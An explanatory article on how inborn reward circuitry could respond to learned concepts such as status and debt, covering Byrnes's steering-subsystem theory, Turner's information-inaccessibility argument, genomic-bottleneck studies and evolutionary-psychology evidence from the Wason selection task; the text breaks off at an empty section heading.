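# The symbol grounding problem for innate value signals: how inborn reward can respond to status, debt and other learned concepts

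## Inborn rewards, learned concepts and the gap between them

The symbol grounding problem for innate value signals is the open problem, in neuroscience, psychology and artificial intelligence, of explaining how inborn circuitry can respond to a concept it does not contain. An innate value signal is a reward, aversion or other evaluative reaction that comes from brain circuitry the genome specifies, such as the pleasantness of sugar or the unpleasantness of pain. People also feel pride, shame and resentment about reputations, friendships and debts, but they seem to learn the concepts of those things through experience.

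Adam Marblestone, the head of Convergent Research and a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, says in the magazine Asterisk that he would almost certainly feel ashamed if he made a mistake in front of another scientist whose work he admires. He thinks much of that feeling comes from a negative reward signal from old, mostly fixed parts of the brain. Yet those parts have no representation of "scientist" or "professional acquaintance", and he thinks even "respect" and "status" are too complex for them. In Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone*, he gave a version in which the admired person is absent. He imagines that the AI researcher Yann LeCun is listening to the podcast and objecting that Marblestone has garbled his theory. The thought alone is enough to embarrass him, though he sees no frown and hears no angry voice.

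Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose theory Marblestone is describing, prefers the example of an insult. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, which he last revised in March 2025, an acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply she thinks he is stupid. To feel the sting, a listener has to parse the sentence, know something about politics and Rita, and work out what she left unsaid, all of which relies on knowledge gained from experience. Byrnes nevertheless traces the sting to an inborn drive to feel liked and admired, above all by people one admires.

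Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt that people simply learn to want admiration because it brings other benefits, an explanation that would remove much of the puzzle. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing they could notice. Byrnes would be much happier to hear that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even one better placed to help him. The craving also seems to exist in every culture but varies greatly between individuals, and is nearly absent in some psychopaths. Sensitivity to pain and hunger varies in the same way, whereas a useful learned trick, such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, tends to turn up in everybody. These everyday observations make an inborn drive plausible but don't settle the matter, since a child who learned to seek praise because it led to treats could keep seeking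 it after the treats stopped.

### Reward, prediction and correction

A reward signal is a number or other signal that strengthens the thoughts or actions that led to it, and reinforcement learning is learning from such signals. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, illustrate this with the chess program AlphaZero. Its reward function checks for checkmate, then returns +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. AlphaZero learns all its strategy from this one rule, although the rule itself contains none.

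The rule works because the program stores the position in a format its designers fixed in advance, so a few lines of code can look up where the king is and whether it has a legal move. Nobody has found an equivalent lookup for shame.

A person's knowledge of colleagues and politics is part of a world model, the learned concepts and expectations that a brain or program uses to represent its surroundings. In Byrnes's account, the brain builds this model mainly by predicting its own sensory input. It learns patterns, then patterns among those patterns, and eventually some of them correspond to a person such as Rita or an idea such as sarcasm. Nobody has to tell the brain what the patterns are, because the next moment's input shows whether the prediction was right.

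Supervised learning also needs a ground-truth signal, which gives the correct answer for each training example. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* gives the example of an engineer at a restaurant chain who has to predict sales at possible new sites. The engineer uses a neural network to predict sales from local unemployment rates, restaurant ratings and grocery prices. For existing restaurants, the engineer compares the prediction with the true sales figure, which is the ground truth, and adjusts the network to shrink the error. A reward differs from ground truth because it grades an action without showing what the right one would have been. Without the sales records, the engineer could not tell which adjustments would improve the predictions, however much data there was on grocery prices.

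### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes sorts brain parts by whether they learn from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Blank flash drives and neural networks with random starting weights also meet this definition. He gives the name "learning subsystem" to the brain parts that meet it, which are the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. These make up more than 90 percent of the human brain. The hypothalamus, brainstem and a few small neighbouring regions work from birth, and he calls them the "steering subsystem".

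Learning from scratch is a narrower claim than the blank slate. On Byrnes's view, the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each region learns, all of which could be very complicated, but not what each region learns. A newborn's cortex would be equipped to form a concept of a colleague but would not yet have one.

Both subsystems receive information from the senses, by separate routes. The learning subsystem gets rich data through areas such as the visual cortex, and it sends predictions and plans to the steering subsystem. The steering subsystem has its own, cruder senses. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, applies inborn rules to detect motion, faces and threats, a cell group lower in the brainstem processes taste, and other signals carry information about the state of the body. The steering subsystem uses all this to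 compute rewards and corrections for the learning subsystem, and it also triggers some behaviour directly. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects straight to a circuit for running away.

One group of neurons in the hypothalamus shows how much such a circuit can do with a simple trigger. Byrnes writes that when the body is short of food, these cells produce hunger and start rewarding the cortex for getting food, while they turn down fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. He expects comparable small circuits to underlie the drive to feel admired. Steering circuits are not completely fixed, since they do change with experience. For example, a mouse that keeps winning fights becomes more aggressive through a change in its hypothalamus. But a circuit that changes only by adjusting one or a few numbers cannot store a concept of Rita.

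Chen and Macosko, who study brain cells at the Broad Institute, have adopted the same division, though they also place the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, on the steering side. They distinguish this division from Paul MacLean's "triune brain", the popular picture of a reptilian core under newer mammalian layers. They note that both subsystems are ancient and that the steering side houses compassion and curiosity as well as thirst. The puzzle of how inborn reward can respond to learned concepts is hardest for those who think the cortex learns from scratch, a view that is far from generally accepted. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides to reject it, and he is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept it, since few have considered the question in those terms.

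### What signal could correct the learning?

A steering circuit computes a fixed function of the signals that reach it, r = f(s, b, p), where r is the reward, s is the output of the inborn senses, b is the state of the body and p is whatever arrives on the lines from the learning subsystem. The genome specifies f and which lines exist.

The thought that Rita takes you for a fool is a pattern of activity, z, across a great many cortical neurons, rather than one of these inputs, and nothing about z marks it as an insult. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares the contents of the world model to unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Someone else at the same table will hold the same thought in a different pattern, because they learned about Rita, politics and irony from different experiences in a different order. For the reward to turn negative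 at the right moment, some mapping g has to convert z into a signal on one of the lines p, and each person needs a different g. According to a 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the state of the world model that represents "someone insulting me" has to trigger a suitable inborn reaction, and the brain must have some way of arranging that.

If nothing in the genome can specify where a learned concept will end up, then the genome cannot supply g ready-made, and g has to be learned. The AI researcher Alex Turner calls this difficulty information inaccessibility. Byrnes objects that appealing to the brain's general ability to learn explains nothing until we identify the signal that corrects the learning.

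The inborn signal for cake is easy to identify. Sugar on the tongue activates an inborn taste circuit, which can signal whether each bite is sweet. A learning process can then find the patterns that tend to precede the "sweet" signal, such as the sight of icing or the word "cake", even though no inborn circuit contains the concept of a cake.

Learning to detect insults in the same way would require a correction signal that is on when someone has just insulted you and off otherwise. But a circuit that could produce this signal would already have to tell insults apart from other remarks, which is the ability the learning was supposed to provide. Shame can't serve as the correction signal either, because something must have triggered it the first time.

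Inborn bodily signals offer a partial solution. Pain and hunger have inborn sensors, and a child might learn that harsh words often come before a slap or a missed supper. Insults would then hurt because they predict bodily harm. This may well explain some of the hurt, but it fits badly with the Tom Hanks case, which has no bodily consequences either way. If Byrnes is right that the drive is inborn, there must be a more specific signal that is simple enough for a steering circuit to compute and occurs often enough when other people approve or disapprove. His proposal relies on learned predictors, circuits that learn which thoughts come before a given inborn signal, so its success depends on which signal is chosen. He concedes that a critic could instead conclude that no such signal exists and that the assumption of learning from scratch is therefore false. He does not believe this, but he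 counts it as a possible answer.

### Harnad's problem and this one

The name comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), in which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning within the system itself, when all their apparent meaning might come from the people who interpret them. He had in mind programs that manipulate tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner would keep going from one meaningless string to another. A codebreaker might still manage it with the help of a first language and some knowledge of the world, but Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for a person with no first language, who would have neither.

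Harnad's remedy is to tie the elementary symbols to the senses and build longer strings of symbols from them. "Horse" gets its meaning through a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else people might mistake for them. Harnad wrote that a few of these detectors may be inborn, but evolution could hardly have provided for every category people need, so they must learn most of them. He still applies this standard in *Language Writ Large* (2024), where he denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes, because it has no direct sensory and motor link between its words and the things they refer to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also presents Harnad's question as one about intrinsic meaning, the kind that does not depend on an outside interpreter.

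By that standard, the concept of Rita is already grounded. The listener built it from her face, her voice and years of her remarks, and it refers to Rita whether or not anybody else interprets it. The missing connection is inside the listener's brain, between a pattern that already has meaning and circuits that cannot decode it. Harnad's remedy does not help, because a concept can be well connected to the eyes and ears and still provide no signal the hypothalamus can use.

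Byrnes's problem requires less than the standard symbol grounding problem in one respect, because the steering subsystem never has to represent what a scientist is. It only needs a signal that comes on at roughly the right times, good enough to determine which social reaction a thought should evoke. Byrnes's loose description of his puzzle as "a kind of" symbol grounding problem is therefore appropriate.

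### Smell and social standing

Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, described the same gap in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He could imagine how genes produce a desire for good-smelling food, because a smell is a chemical and genes could connect the sensor for it to the neurons that release dopamine, a messenger substance involved in reward. But no sensor detects a person's standing in society. The brain must combine many pieces of information to work out what other people think, and evolution somehow made people care about the result. "I'm unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done," he said. He suggested that evolution might have picked out fixed locations in the brain, but rejected that guess a minute later.

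Byrnes had already published a hypothesis by then, so the remark is poor evidence that none exists. Marblestone told Patel the following month that Byrnes had essentially answered the question, though he also called the work very speculative. Sutskever added that social desires evolved recently and quickly, which would require a mechanism that evolution could reach in few steps. He also said that even people with severe mental and emotional difficulties tend to have these desires. Both points are uncertain. Byrnes suspects that a bird, the Arabian babbler, may have something like the drive to feel admired, in which case the drive need not have originated in recent human evolution. The psychopaths he describes count against the second point.

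The contrast with smell holds despite these doubts. A given odour molecule binds to much the same receptors in nearly every human nose, and did so long before anyone had a profession. Insults share no chemical or shape that a receptor could detect. An insult can be a sentence, an unanswered letter or a raised eyebrow, and the same sentence may be a joke when it comes from a close friend.

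## Why the genome cannot simply wire reward to a concept

The simplest way to make insults hurt would be an inborn connection from the neurons that represent "someone is insulting me" to the circuits that issue aversion. In 2022 Turner argued that the genome almost certainly cannot specify such a connection. The argument rests on three premises:

1. People learn abstract concepts such as death, status and fraud, probably in a cortex that starts out more or less random.
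2. Before the learning happens, nothing determines which neurons will come to represent a given concept, so it has no predictable "neural address".
3. An inborn circuit that responds to a concept has to connect to the neurons that represent it, so the genome would need their address in advance.

If all three hold, information inaccessibility prevents the genome from specifying a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death.

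Turner illustrates the argument with a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees for their own sake. They might write a function that counts the trees the AI believes exist, according to its world model. But they have to write it before training, when the network contains only random numbers. Even if the AI will eventually have a concept of a tree much like ours, the engineers don't know which parts of the network will encode it, or how. The genome has the same problem with the cortex. Engineers could at least search the network after training, whereas a genome stays the same from conception onwards.

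Turner lists eleven things that, by this reasoning, no inborn circuit can detect. Several are social: that someone outranks you, that someone is scamming you, or that you are thinking about your family or about cheating on your partner. Others involve reasoning, such as noticing a sunk cost (money or effort that you can't recover) or telling reality from fiction. The list also includes changes in a person's whole picture of the world. People who learn that animals consist of cells still love their dogs, and Turner doubts that the genome contains a procedure for carrying the attachment over to the new picture.

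Turner accepts that there can be inborn circuits for any sensory input that arrives in a fixed format. The cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable locations, so the genome could connect them to a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers reward.

### Three possibilities and a changing estimate

People do resent being scammed, and most of them care about their families. Turner concludes that at least one of these statements must be true:

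- The genome overcomes information inaccessibility, and AI engineers could overcome it too.
- The genome overcomes it in a way that engineers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly reach the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

Turner argues for the third statement and thinks that either the first or the third would be hugely important for AI. If the first is true, there is a technique that engineers could borrow. If the third is true, simple inborn rewards and a learning process are enough to produce people who care about each other, and engineers might be able to do something similar without reading an AI's concepts. The third statement also allows exceptions, since the genome could specify a few concepts but not the rest.

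In the original essay, Turner gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had found some workaround for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Turner raised the figure to about 8 percent, now for the claim that the genome can access several interesting mental events.

In August 2022 the figure fell to 3 percent because of a 1950s dispute about instinct. The animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz had attributed the pecking of newborn chicks to an inborn tendency. His critic Daniel Lehrman cited embryo research tracing it to movements the chick makes inside the egg, and complained that calling a behaviour innate stops people from asking how it develops. That is a good reason to distrust the word "innate", but it has little bearing on whether a circuit can locate a concept, so it seems a weak reason to cut the odds by more than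 half.

The largest change came in October 2024, when Turner went up to 30 percent because of a new method for training artificial networks. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every connection in the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes how to multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. Most masks consist of ones and zeros, so only the chosen parts of the network learn from the example, though the whole network still processes it. Engineers can therefore decide in advance roughly where the network will store what it learns from a certain kind of data.

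If brains do something similar, premise 2 is doubtful, because the learning rule itself would put some concepts in predictable places. Turner notes that it isn't clear whether the genome can or does route learning in this way. The method also needs something to sort the examples first. An inborn face detector could do this for faces, and so reserve a patch of cortex for learning about people, but no simple inborn detector could do the same for insults.

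Premise 3 has a weakness too, because a circuit might find a concept by how it behaves instead of where it is. One critic of Turner's essay imagined a genome that encodes a few crude images of trees, and a process that searches the developed brain for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. A similar search might find the concept of death from a few clues, such as that it follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner granted that this is possible in theory, but compared it to the many plausible ideas for aligning AI that fail when tried. "Serious illness" is also a learned concept, so the genome would have to find that one first. Crude sensory clues avoid this regress and are the basis of proxy matching, the proposal that a simple inborn detector picks out a learned one.

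### A fixed place in the cortex

The most direct reply to the argument is that concepts do form in predictable places. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever briefly considered the idea that the genome might specify a location in the brain and make people care about whatever activates it. He reasoned that cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so the neurons that process speech have to sit close together and form a speech region.

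This explains why the cortex has regions, but not why they fall in similar places in different people. The genome does specify large-scale wiring, which probably accounts for much of this similarity. Signals from the eyes arrive at the back of the cortex in nearly everyone, so detectors for edges form there. Neighbouring areas that receive their output can learn shapes, and areas further along can learn faces and people. The concept of a person might then end up in a fairly constant position relative to the visual areas, even though nobody is born with it.

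Turner considered and rejected this possibility because of people born blind, the same evidence that Patel raised with Sutskever. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) reports brain scans of blind and sighted adults listening to sentences. The comparison material included backward speech, lists of words and "jabberwocky", which is grammatical but has nonsense in place of nouns and verbs. These were harder to remember than real sentences, so a region that responds only to effort should have responded more to them. In the blind group, parts of the left visual cortex responded more to the sentences and, like ordinary language regions, were sensitive to both grammar and word meaning.

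Turner inferred that the concept of a person must lie in a radically different position in a blind person's brain than in a sighted person's. A circuit that checked the usual position would miss it, and blind people would lack whatever social concern the circuit was meant to produce. Since blind people care about others, Turner concluded that the circuit either does not exist or does not explain why people care.

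That inference goes too far, because the blind participants also used the usual language regions, in much the same way as sighted people. Language processing had spread into the visual cortex while continuing in those regions. Turner also wrote that even the broad area for language varies from person to person, but Bedny and colleagues describe it as highly consistent, even between speakers of Mandarin and users of sign languages.

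Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009) ran a more direct test in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, which studied how people think about other minds. Blind and sighted adults listened to stories about people's beliefs, bodily sensations such as hunger, and physical representations such as photographs. The stories about beliefs activated the same set of regions in both groups, whereas Turner's argument depends on the regions differing. This does not show that the genome fixes the location, because other kinds of experience, such as language, might be responsible, as MIT News reported at the time.

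Much of the visual cortex also keeps its layout in blindness. According to the review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, an area that responds to visible motion in sighted people responds to heard and felt motion in blind people.

Sutskever dropped his idea for a different reason. Some people lose half of their brain in childhood, and all their brain regions seem to move into the other half. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied four adults who had been treated for epilepsy. Surgeons had removed or disconnected one hemisphere in each of them, at ages from three months to twenty years. Three had lost the right hemisphere, which many researchers consider the more important one for emotion and social life.

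The four participants watched a short animated film that engages one brain network that processes other people's thoughts and another that processes their pain and other bodily states. Both networks looked surprisingly typical in the remaining hemisphere, although the activity had reorganised differently in each person. They described some everyday difficulties, such as having few friends, but none had consistently impaired social and emotional processing.

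These patients are good evidence against a single set of coordinates in one hemisphere, but weaker evidence against matching coordinates in both. The two networks normally extend across both hemispheres, so a person who loses the right hemisphere still has the left half of each network. Similarly, after severe early damage to the left hemisphere, language seems to settle in the corresponding regions on the right.

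A more serious problem for the fixed-location idea is that brain regions are too coarse. The regions for other minds become active when you consider what Rita believes, presumably whether she believes you are brilliant or a fool. An inborn connection from such a region could signal to a steering circuit that you are thinking about someone's mind, which might be useful, but not whether pride or shame is called for. Distinguishing pride from shame would require a connection to particular neurons within the region, and none of these studies shows that those neurons are in the same place in any two people.

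### How much wiring fits in a genome?

A separate argument against inborn wiring compares the size of the genome with the size of the brain. One commenter on the essay *The heritability of human values* cited roughly 25,000 human genes and about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), or about four billion synapses per gene. The same commenter guessed that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

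*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the genome with the brain's wiring in bits rather than genes, since one gene can hold far more than one bit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table with one bit for every possible connection between them needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds up to about 200 million, so it could list the worm's whole wiring diagram many times over. The human genome holds around a billion bits, but the human cortex has about ten billion neurons, and a list of their connections would take at least 10^15 bits. The genome is too small by a factor of between 100,000 and a million.

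Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of the paper's authors, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome cannot specify the cortex connection by connection, but it can contain rules for making connections, and a short rule can produce a very large network. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, produces a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a compressed model that evolution has encoded over many generations and that each new individual decodes. The resulting behaviour can be quite specific. Newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and mice respond to looming shapes.

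Shuvaev and colleagues tested how far such compression can go in artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a label made of ones and zeros. A much smaller network, the "genome", received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generated the large network. The researchers trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used it to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle. They were looking for a genome G that minimises

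J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the error of the generated network before any training of its own, H is the information content of the genome, and γ sets how heavily that content counts. In practice they chose a genome size and then minimised the error.

| Task | Compression | Performance before training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% after full training |
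| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% after full training |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% after full training |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold to about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as after training | |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to its final level | |

Guessing would get 10 percent of the digits or photographs right. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections in the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so the arrangement of the connections mattered. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) has since extended the approach to recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network. Recurrent networks produced by a small generating network performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible.

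Inborn detectors are unlikely to take up too much space in the genome. The genome that produced 94 percent accuracy on digits consisted of 1,973 numbers, or about 63,000 bits at 32 bits each. A billion-bit genome could hold thousands of recognisers of that size and still have room for instructions to build a body.

The simulations do not solve the address problem, because the small network generated a recogniser for digits and never had to find one that had formed through an individual's experience. Each digit had a fixed output neuron, and a handwritten 7 looked much the same in every cycle. The results therefore support the view that people are born with some concepts, which contradicts premise 1, but they give no reason to reject premises 2 and 3 for a concept such as "professional acquaintance".

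A compressed network generated for digits learned to sort pictures of clothing a little more slowly than a blank one did. In the network generated for photographs, the first two layers sped up learning on images of house numbers, but the last two slowed it down. General features of images seem to survive the bottleneck in a reusable form, while more specialised knowledge slows learning on new tasks. The analogy with evolution is loose because the researchers fed what each network had learned back into its genome, which does not happen in real inheritance.

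Turner's argument is therefore much stronger when it rests on where concepts are located in the brain than when it rests on the genome's limited capacity. Encoding a single connection between two known places would take very little information, but the place where a learned concept will form is unknown.

### What counts as "directly"

Ngo objected that Turner's wording was too strong. Turner had called learned concepts "inaccessible" to the genome, while accepting that the genome indirectly influences what people value. Ngo argued that what one person considers indirect influence, another might consider direct specification. He found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Turner's view or only with its presentation.

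Turner replied that, as the essay had already defined it, the genome reaches the concept of death directly if it hard-codes a circuit that fires when the person is thinking about death and not otherwise. Turner admitted that this might leave some room for doubt, and later added an example. Nearly everyone develops edge detectors in the visual cortex, but Turner does not count them as directly specified, because the brain learns them from ordinary visual input. By the same standard, a bias that reliably emerges from the way the brain learns is not directly specified either, even if everybody has it.

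Another participant in the discussion considered "directly specified" ill-defined and proposed measuring how much a trait depends on the genome and how much on the environment. A third suggested looking for a gene whose only observable effect is to change how its carriers think about seeking power. Such a gene would show that the genome has fine control over that concept, even if the control is indirect. Neither proposal would reveal the mechanism. The heritability of values does not reveal it either, because a gene can shift a trait through a long chain of learning.

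Turner's definition at least requires a mechanism, but it also makes the conclusion narrower than the word "inaccessible" suggests. The conclusion rules out an insult detector that the genome wires in advance, but not one that forms during childhood under the guidance of a simpler inborn signal. An adult with a detector learned this way would be hurt by an insult just the same.

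## The view that motives come with inborn concepts

Turner's argument assumes that people learn abstract concepts from experience, and many evolutionary psychologists reject that assumption. If natural selection supplied both the concept of being cheated and the anger at being cheated, the two could be connected from the start. Inborn circuits would then not have to locate a learned concept in the cortex.

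Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that many inborn motives could not work without inborn concepts. They count a trait as innate if it reliably develops across the normal range of environments for the species, even if it appears long after birth and needs experience to develop. A concept of debt could therefore be innate even if children acquire it by taking part in exchanges. The dispute with Byrnes and Turner is about whether that development is guided by general learning rules, applied to whatever the child encounters, or by machinery that evolved for this one subject.

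### Why a motive would need a concept

Tooby and colleagues begin with a test for theories of learning. A proposed learning process must produce the abilities people have, using only information available in their surroundings, and must not produce abilities or fears that people lack. A general-purpose learner in an American city, for instance, should come to fear cars, stoves and stairs. Yet in a 1965 survey, Chicago schoolchildren said they most feared things like lions, tigers, snakes and monsters. This example is weaker than it looks, because children hear many stories about lions and monsters and very few about stoves.

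The linguist Noam Chomsky had similarly argued that children could not work out grammar from the sentences they hear unless they were born with some of it. Tooby and colleagues agree, but they think his argument did not settle the matter. Grammatical patterns seem to be present in speech, so a sceptic can always hope that somebody will invent a better way of extracting them. Tooby and colleagues wanted a case where the senses do not supply the required information at all, and they found it in the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. For example, a human infant is something to care for to its mother, a meal to a predator and a home to a parasite, though all three may receive much the same sensory information about it.

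The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The senses carry no information about value, so an animal has to start with some inborn valuations.
2. A valuation has to apply to something. A preference for being far from snakes is useless to an animal that cannot tell snakes from other things.
3. Whatever picks out the object is a concept, even if only a skeletal one.
4. Different goals need different criteria. Nobody could choose food by its kindness or friends by their flavour, so there must be many such concepts.

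Byrnes and Turner can accept the first step, because the steering subsystem is an inborn source of value. Tooby and colleagues likewise write that the real debate is over how large the initial set must be. The argument therefore rules out a learner with no inborn values at all, which neither Byrnes nor Turner proposes.

The third step is harder to assess. A taste circuit distinguishes sugar from salt, and calling that a skeletal concept of sweetness does little harm. But it doesn't follow that people have an inborn concept of debt. Showing that they do requires showing that feelings about debt could not arise from simpler inborn valuations plus learning. Tooby and colleagues accept this requirement. They see no need for an inborn motive to walk, for example, because walking gets people to other things they want.

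### A motive to avoid snakes

Their most detailed example is a system for avoiding snakes. Its first component responds to certain shapes and movements by attaching an internal tag, "snake", to the object. A second works out the distance between the tagged object and something the person values, such as their own body or their child. A third makes shorter distances more unpleasant. Other systems must be able to use the result, because a parent may have to approach a python to free a child from its coils.

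Experience then adjusts the system. Fear presumably fades slowly after harmless encounters and rises sharply after an injury. It also rises when another person looks frightened of a snake, but seeing someone frightened of a rabbit does not produce a fear of rabbits in the same way. Learning from other people's fear like this requires some inborn grasp that a frightened face is a reaction to something, and that a snake is a likely cause. On this account, even a simple motive needs several concepts that work together.

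Turner's argument is compatible with such a tag, because the first component works on visual input. Fear is harder to explain when no snake is in view. If a camper is frightened on hearing that there is a snake in the tent, the tag must somehow have become attached to the learned concept that the sentence activates.

Tooby and colleagues have a partial answer, which they call "minimal sufficient specification". Evolution need only provide the simplest cue that picks out the right objects. To direct sexual attraction, for instance, a developing brain might in principle need only one cue that separates males from females and a setting for which of the two to pursue. Once the cue has sorted people into two groups, a much richer concept can form around each. They say little about how the tag moves from the cue to the richer concept. This version is much closer to Byrnes's position than the phrase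 "innate ideas" suggests, because a cortex that learns from scratch could build the richer concept while the inborn part only recognised the cue.

### Debt as a set of inborn concepts

Debt is a better test than snakes because it has no characteristic look or sound. In the 1960s Toma, a !Kung man in the Kalahari desert, gave especially generous gifts of antelope fat to people who owned things he wanted. He did not need to state terms, because everyone understood that accepting such a gift created an obligation. *Neurocognitive Adaptations Designed for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2005) uses his case to introduce the theory that people have evolved mechanisms for reasoning about exchange.

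The theory centres on the "social contract", a rule of the form "if you accept a benefit from someone, you must satisfy that person's requirement". The mind is supposed to represent such a rule with a small stock of built-in concepts:

- A **benefit** is something that one party wants and the other controls.
- A **requirement** is what the provider asks for in return.
- Someone who takes the benefit has an **obligation** to meet the requirement, and someone who has met the requirement has an **entitlement** to the benefit.
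- **Cheating** is intentionally taking the benefit without meeting the requirement.

How these concepts apply depends on whose side one takes. A pension is a benefit to the employee and a requirement for the employer, so each counts different things as cheating. The concepts also support inferences that formal logic does not. In an exchange, "If you take the benefit, you owe the requirement" implies that anyone who meets the requirement may take the benefit, even though "if P then Q" does not by itself imply "if Q then P".

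Cosmides and Tooby derive the need to detect cheats from evolutionary game theory. Someone who helps everybody loses something each time they help a cheat, who benefits and gives nothing back. Cheats therefore leave more offspring, and unconditional helpers die out. People who help only those who reciprocate can survive, but only if they can tell who has cheated. Honest mistakes matter much less, because they don't show that a person will cheat in future.

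This explains why an ability to detect cheats would be useful, but it does not show that the ability has its own inborn concepts, since useful abilities can also be learned.

### Testing the theory with four cards

Most of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In one version, a doctor believes that people with the fictional Ebbinghaus disease are always forgetful. Four cards represent four patients. Each card has the patient's disease status on one side and the state of their memory on the other, and the visible sides read:

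- has Ebbinghaus disease
- does not have Ebbinghaus disease
- is forgetful
- is not forgetful

The task is to turn over only the cards that could reveal an exception to the doctor's rule. The first card could, because its other side may show that the patient has a good memory. The last card could too, because it shows a patient with a good memory who may have the disease. The other two could not, because the rule doesn't apply to healthy people and allows for other causes of forgetfulness. Only 26 percent of 111 college students chose the right pair.

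In another version of the task, parents require any of their teenagers who borrows the car to fill the tank. The cards read "borrowed car", "did not borrow car", "filled up tank" and "did not fill up tank". The correct choices are the first and last cards, by the same logic as before, but this time 76 percent of people found them. Across many studies, 5 to 30 percent of people succeed with abstract or descriptive rules, and 65 to 80 percent with social contracts.

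Cosmides and Tooby report a series of variations designed to find out what causes the difference:

| Rule | How the story presents it | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar rules, such as one linking cassava root to tattoos | a description of what people do | under 25% |
| The same unfamiliar rules | a benefit that people must earn | over 70% |
| Wear a piece of volcanic rock if you go out at night | the activity is a treat | 80% |
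| Wear a piece of volcanic rock if you take out the garbage at night | the activity is a chore | 44% |
| One social contract | the suspect has a reason to cheat | 68% |
| The same social contract | the suspect means well but is inattentive | 27% |

The cassava result counts against the idea that people succeed only because they have practised with a particular rule. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for rules about permission. The volcanic rock result is evidence against their theory, because both versions are permission rules and the scheme should have worked equally well on each.

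Another version reverses the clauses, as in "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50." Someone looking for cheats should check whoever took the money and whoever kept the watch. Those cards are the wrong pair logically, yet about 70 percent of people chose them when the rule described an exchange, and almost nobody did when it described a fact. Describing an exchange therefore does more than make people think logically.

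### Is it the exchange or the wording?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 2000 that the comparison was unfair. In the disease problem the doctor may be wrong, so people have to reason about whether the rule is true. In the car problem the parents' rule is in force, and people only have to reason from it, which Fodor thought was easier. The better performance on the car problem would then come from the type of rule rather than from exchange.

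Cosmides and Tooby answer that the garbage rule and the rule about the inattentive suspect are also in force, yet people do badly on both. This is a good reply to the claim that Fodor's distinction explains all the results, though the distinction may still explain some of them, because the 44 percent score on the garbage rule is well above the usual score for descriptive rules.

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto raised a broader objection in 1995. According to their relevance theory, people understand a sentence by drawing the conclusions that seem most worthwhile for the least effort, then choose the cards those conclusions bring to mind. A story about teenagers who borrow the car brings to mind a teenager who returns it with an empty tank. A story about a disease does not usually bring to mind a patient with a good memory, but a suitable story could. Sperber and his colleagues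 constructed descriptive problems that most people solved. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that Sperber doubts the card task can support such strong claims about human reasoning.

Relevance theory can accommodate several results in the table. A violation is interesting when somebody might steal a treat, but few people would sneak out to do a chore. An honest mistake is also less interesting than a fraud. To separate the two theories, researchers need two kinds of problem that ordinary people find equally easy, only one of which involves exchange. For the other kind, Cosmides and Tooby use rules about precautions, such as wearing a gas mask when working with toxic gases. They argue that if relevance theory were right, a general process of comprehension would handle both kinds, so brain damage should impair both or neither.

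### The patient R.M.

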